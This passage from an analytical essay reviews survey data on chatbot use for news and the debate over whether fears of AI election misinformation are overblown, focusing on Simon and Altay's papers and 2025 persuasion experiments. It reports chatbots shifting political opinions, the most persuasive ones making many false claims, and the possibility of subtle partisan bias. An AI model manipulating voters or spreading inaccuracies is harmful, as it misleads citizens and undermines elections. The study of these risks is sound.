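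According to the chapter, 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, 35 per cent get the latest news and 33 per cent ask whether a source is reliable. Most of these uses are impossible with a newspaper article, which may be why chatbots have so far supplemented other sources more than replaced them. Forty-four per cent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users.

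Election information shows a similar pattern. In their 2024 study, Simon and his co-authors cited a Pew Research Center finding that 2 per cent of Americans had used ChatGPT to find out about the election. Wilkins reports that by October 2026, 8 per cent of US voters told Pew they had used a chatbot for this purpose. The two questions differ, but 8 per cent is still small for a country where about half of adults use chatbots.

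### Why limited use may be misleading

All these surveys depend on what people remember and how they understand the question. Two British figures from 2024 show how much that can affect the results. Simon and his co-authors reported that about 40 per cent of people in the UK had used a chatbot and that 22 per cent of those had used one to get information, or roughly 9 per cent of the population. AISI found that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used one for information relevant to their vote, which should be a smaller group because the use is narrower. The surveys differed in timing and wording, but a gap like this makes it unwise to rely on small percentages.

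It is especially unclear what counts as news. Someone who asks ChatGPT why petrol prices have risen may think of it as looking something up, not getting news. In the 2025 survey, 15 per cent of people had used AI that week to research a topic and 11 per cent to answer a factual question, and some of this use presumably concerned current events. The 6 per cent figure for people who said they got news this way may therefore be too low.

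A more serious objection, which Simon and his co-authors raise themselves, is that people no longer need to open a chatbot to get answers from AI. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 54 per cent of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week, compared with 34 per cent who had used a standalone system. Only a third of those who saw such answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources. For publishers who depend on Google for readers, this could matter much more than whether people ask ChatGPT for headlines.

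It is unclear how much of that exposure involves news. Google does not show AI summaries for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, though it does show them for background questions about the same events. The 54 per cent figure is therefore too high an estimate of the share of people who get news from AI, and the chatbot figure is probably too low. Neither survey measures the actual share, which probably lies between the two.

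Use of chatbots for news also varies widely by age. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 data, 17 per cent of the youngest group use them for news each week, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest, and use grew most among people aged 25 to 34. The figure for heavy news consumers is 18 per cent, so publishers may see the effects first among their best customers. If today's young users keep the habit, average use will rise even if older people do not change their behaviour. A single survey cannot show whether they will keep it, since young people are the first to try most new technologies but do not continue using all of them.

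## The argument that fears of AI misinformation are overblown

Simon first argued in 2023, with Altay and Mercier, that fears of AI misinformation were overblown. He and Altay extended the argument after the 2024 elections. Experiments have since shown that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Simon accepts this, so the dispute is now mostly about whether such chatbots will influence many voters outside experiments.

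### The 2023 article

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) respond to fears that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and make it easier to tailor to individuals.

On quantity, they argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. More falsehoods make a difference only if people want more than they can already find. False claims are already plentiful, cheap to make and rarely behind paywalls, yet the average internet user sees very few. A small, very active group consumes most of them. These people tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they consume more misinformation because they look for it, not because they have special access. Attention is also limited, so extra articles have no effect if nobody reads them.

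On the quality of fakes, Simon and his co-authors point out that Photoshop has let people make convincing ones for decades. Propagandists often don't bother, perhaps because a polished image can look less authentic than a rough one. Most people also get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the better fakes. Simon and his co-authors similarly argue that AI did not create the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest politician gains from dismissing real evidence as fake. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before ChatGPT existed.

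Personalisation is an extension of microtargeting, which means sending people different messages based on data about them. AI can write a separate message for every voter, but it does not make it cheaper for a campaign to get each message to the right person. The language models of 2023 also had no direct information about their users. Evidence on microtargeting suggested that its effects were small and depended heavily on context.

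All three authors drew on their earlier research. Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher had found that people turned to trustworthy news outlets during the pandemic in 2020. Altay and Alberto Acerbi had found that people consider misinformation a threat partly because they assume others are gullible. Mercier contributed the theory that people are hard to persuade. Simon had written sceptically about microtargeting in 2019, and his COVID-19 research had shown that much misinformation relies on crude methods.

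### The "20 to 100 times" claim

AI can help journalists as well as propagandists. Simon and his co-authors argue that because reliable content is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for AI to favor misinformation overall. The figure comes from a 2022 research note by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier.

If 5 of every 100 items people see are misleading, and AI makes reliable content 10 per cent more appealing, people see 9.5 more reliable items. To gain as many views, misleading content would have to grow from 5 to 14.5, a rise of 190 per cent. That is 19 times the percentage increase for reliable content. If only 1 item in 100 is misleading, the percentage increase would have to be 99 times that for reliable content.

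| | 5 in 100 misleading | 1 in 100 misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reliable items after a 10% gain | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Gain that misleading content needs to match this | 190% | 990% |
| Ratio of the two gains | 19 | 99 |
| Misleading share of all items afterwards | 12% | 9% |

As the last row shows, the calculation compares the number of extra views on each side, not the share of what people see that is misleading. That share rises whenever misleading content gains more in percentage terms than reliable content. If misleading content doubled while reliable content gained 10 per cent, the misleading share would rise from 5 to almost 9 per cent, even though misleading content's percentage gain would be only 10 times that of reliable content. The share is arguably the better measure, given the paper's point that attention is finite.

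The calculation also assumes that a misleading item does as much harm as a reliable item does good, and it uses an average for the whole population, although a small minority sees most of the misinformation. The calculation gives good reason to doubt that AI falsehoods will overwhelm reliable news, but it does not show that their effect will be small.

### What the 2025 paper adds

Simon and Altay (2025) discuss six fears about AI and elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a much longer paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The three new ones are that voters will rely on chatbots that misinform them, that realistic fakes will make people doubt everything, and that people will form relationships with AI systems that then influence their politics.

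The paper also breaks the fear of a flood of misinformation into three steps: AI has to increase the production of misinformation more than that of reliable information, the misinformation has to reach people and hold their attention, and it has to persuade them. Simon and Altay grant the first step for the sake of argument and call the second the main bottleneck. They accept that AI content could matter more where little other information is available, but see no reason it would do better there than authentic content.

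For the last step they rely on field experiments, which measure the effects of real campaigns on real voters. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 40 such experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The pair also ran nine new experiments, which gave the same average. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. In a third study, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

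These results are strong evidence that advertisements do little. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement cannot answer a voter's objections.

### AI in the 2024 elections

Simon and Altay found few signs of the disaster some commentators had predicted for 2024. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's major elections. The News Literacy Project's figure for the United States was higher, at about 6 per cent, but images and quotations taken out of context were far more common.

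Such counts include only what somebody recognised as AI-generated, so they probably miss a lot of AI-written text. Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed voters on a massive scale, the effect would have shown up even in imperfect data, for example as a gap between polls and results. That seems right for a large effect, but comparing polls with results would not reveal a shift of half a percentage point, which is well within the normal error of polls and can still decide a close race. Simon and Altay themselves say that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

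Slovakia's 2023 election is the best-known possible exception. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip went viral that seemed to show the pro-European candidate committing electoral fraud, and his pro-Russian opponent won. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian sentiment probably explain both the clip's popularity and the result. Their explanation is plausible, but without a measurement of the clip's effect, the case is poor evidence for either side.

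Both papers rely mainly on research from wealthy democracies. The 2023 paper does not rule out worse effects in countries with weaker media, but suggests that the benefits might be larger there too. The 2025 paper includes some evidence from India, South Africa and Bangladesh, all of it suggesting that AI played a small part, but little from authoritarian countries. Simon and Altay argue that AI is hardly needed to change the result where the outcome is largely fixed in advance, but they call for more research because AI could strengthen the methods used to fix it.

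### Why people were so alarmed

Simon and Altay also ask why so many experts expected worse. Technology companies benefit from claims that their products are powerful, even negative ones. Bold predictions attract more attention and funding than cautious ones. Politicians want to be seen to act, and a technology is easier to change before it becomes entrenched. Other people have watched governments or extremists use digital tools against them and have good reason to worry.

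They argue that excessive alarm can do harm by distracting from voter suppression and attacks on journalists, leading to laws that restrict free speech, and making people doubt legitimate election results. However, they concede that the warnings may have helped to prevent harm, and that overreacting may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. The paper's explanation of why people are alarmed is less important to the argument than the election evidence, because it does not show whether the alarm is justified.

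### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In 2023 Simon and his co-authors mentioned in a note that chatbots might befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation, a possibility they called entirely speculative. By 2025 it was one of the six fears. Simon and Altay still doubt it, mainly because long-term romantic partners seem to change each other's political views very little, and they question why a chatbot would do better. But the research they cite also finds that people choose partners who already agree with them, so partners have little to persuade each other of. That doesn't apply to a chatbot with a different aim and millions of users.

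Simon and Altay also now accept that language models are persuasive. Conversations with the models have reduced belief in conspiracy theories and worries about the HPV vaccine. Because the models seem to persuade with facts and well-chosen counterarguments, Simon and Altay suggested that the models might be more persuasive when arguing for positions the evidence supports.

Another change affects the "20 to 100 times" claim. In the 2023 article, Simon and his co-authors knew of no argument that AI would help misinformation far more than reliable news. In the 2025 paper, Simon and Altay assume that cheaper high-quality content will help producers of misinformation proportionally more, because news organisations have reputations to protect and use AI cautiously. This advantage is far smaller than 20 times, but it is enough to increase the share of misleading content people see if that content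 also finds an audience. Simon and Altay think it mostly won't, because people care more about who shares something than about how good it looks. *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version for the Reuters Institute, gives the example of a poor-quality smartphone video, which has far more impact if the BBC shares it than a high-quality video from an ordinary user.

### The persuasion experiments

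The best evidence against Simon's position came in December 2025, when *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. In the *Science* paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 adults in the UK. Several of the researchers work at AISI, the government institute whose study of chatbots and voters' knowledge appears in the previous section.

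Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot and then rated the statements again. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. They measured the chatbot's effect by comparing these participants with a control group that had no such conversation.

Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models in the study, moved opinions by about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message that the same model wrote. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

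The researchers then looked for what made a chatbot more persuasive:

- Size helped somewhat. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- Further training could help more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.
- Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
- Personalisation added only about 0.4 points.

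Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. They estimate that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift people's views by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the study's conditions.

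Falsehood itself does not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both papers, makes the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A chatbot that produces as many claims as possible apparently just gets more of them wrong.

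The *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, used real elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Opponents moved more than supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that roughly six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points.

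### What the experiments mean for Simon's argument

Simon was largely right about personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both of his papers as examples of the view that concerns are overblown. They found that tailoring messages to individuals had a reliable benefit, but a much smaller one than other methods had. They also note that small effects can matter at scale.

The results are stronger evidence against the broader claim that political persuasion is nearly always weak. Vargiu and Nai write that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point and that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". This comparison overstates AI's advantage a little, because someone who moves three points on a scale of support has usually not changed their vote. The experiments also undermine the hope that persuasive chatbots would be accurate, since the most persuasive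 models tended to be among the least accurate.

Simon responds to the AISI study in an opinion article for the news site Transformer, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He accepts its findings, including the one on accuracy, but points out that the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots. Outside a study, a political chatbot has to compete for attention, and people can avoid sources they dislike. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the *Nature* experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in real campaigns are unclear.

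Eight per cent of US voters told Pew they had used a chatbot for election information. If all of them had talked to one that favoured the same candidate, and it had moved them by 3 points, average support for that candidate across all voters would have risen by about a quarter of a point. After a month, less than a tenth of a point would have remained. Real chatbots do not all favour the same candidate, so the actual effect was presumably much smaller. But it would grow in proportion to the number of users, which is rising quickly.

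Hackenburg and colleagues agree that attention is a critical bottleneck. They also report that participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but continued for seven on average. That suggests people find these conversations engaging once they have started, though it doesn't show that they would start one without being paid.

### Attention, the 2026 midterms and trust

Simon's argument about attention applies best to outsiders, such as a foreign government that has to find an audience for its chatbot. It applies less well to the companies that run the most popular chatbots, whose users already come to them with questions. Such a company could favour a candidate without having to seek an audience. Simon and Altay accept that they cannot rule this out. They expect that all but the subtlest attempts would be discovered and provoke a backlash, but a subtle bias would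 be hard to notice in millions of private conversations.

It is harder to establish whether chatbots persuade people in everyday life. Researchers would need to run field experiments, like those on advertising, that measure how people vote when they are free to ignore the chatbot. The US midterms of November 2026 are too recent for much research of this kind, and most of the evidence from before the vote is about how accurate chatbots are.

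Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, describes a different kind of harm. In *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms*, a Tech Policy Press interview introduced in *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections* (Hendrix, 2026), he says that misinformation has led to growing threats of violence against election officials, and that AI is part of the problem because it can support false conspiracy theories.

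Norden gives no estimate of how much AI contributes, and officials received such threats before generative AI was common. But his account complicates the argument of Simon and Altay, who list the intimidation of election officials among the more serious problems that the debate about AI distracts from. If AI makes the intimidation worse, the two problems are not separate. The fact that the average person sees little misinformation is also little reassurance, since a few people who believe a conspiracy theory are enough to threaten an official.

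Simon's main worry is that people will lose trust in institutions. In the Transformer article, he argues that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations could damage democracy more than deliberate manipulation. People already expect AI to make these institutions worse. If they come to believe that politicians use AI to rig elections, they may stop accepting the results, even if such rigging hardly ever happens.

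This view is more pessimistic than his reputation suggests, and he has less evidence for it than for his scepticism about persuasion. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which seeing a deepfake made people trust all types of media less, even after they learned that it was fake. But the participants saw only one short video, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted.
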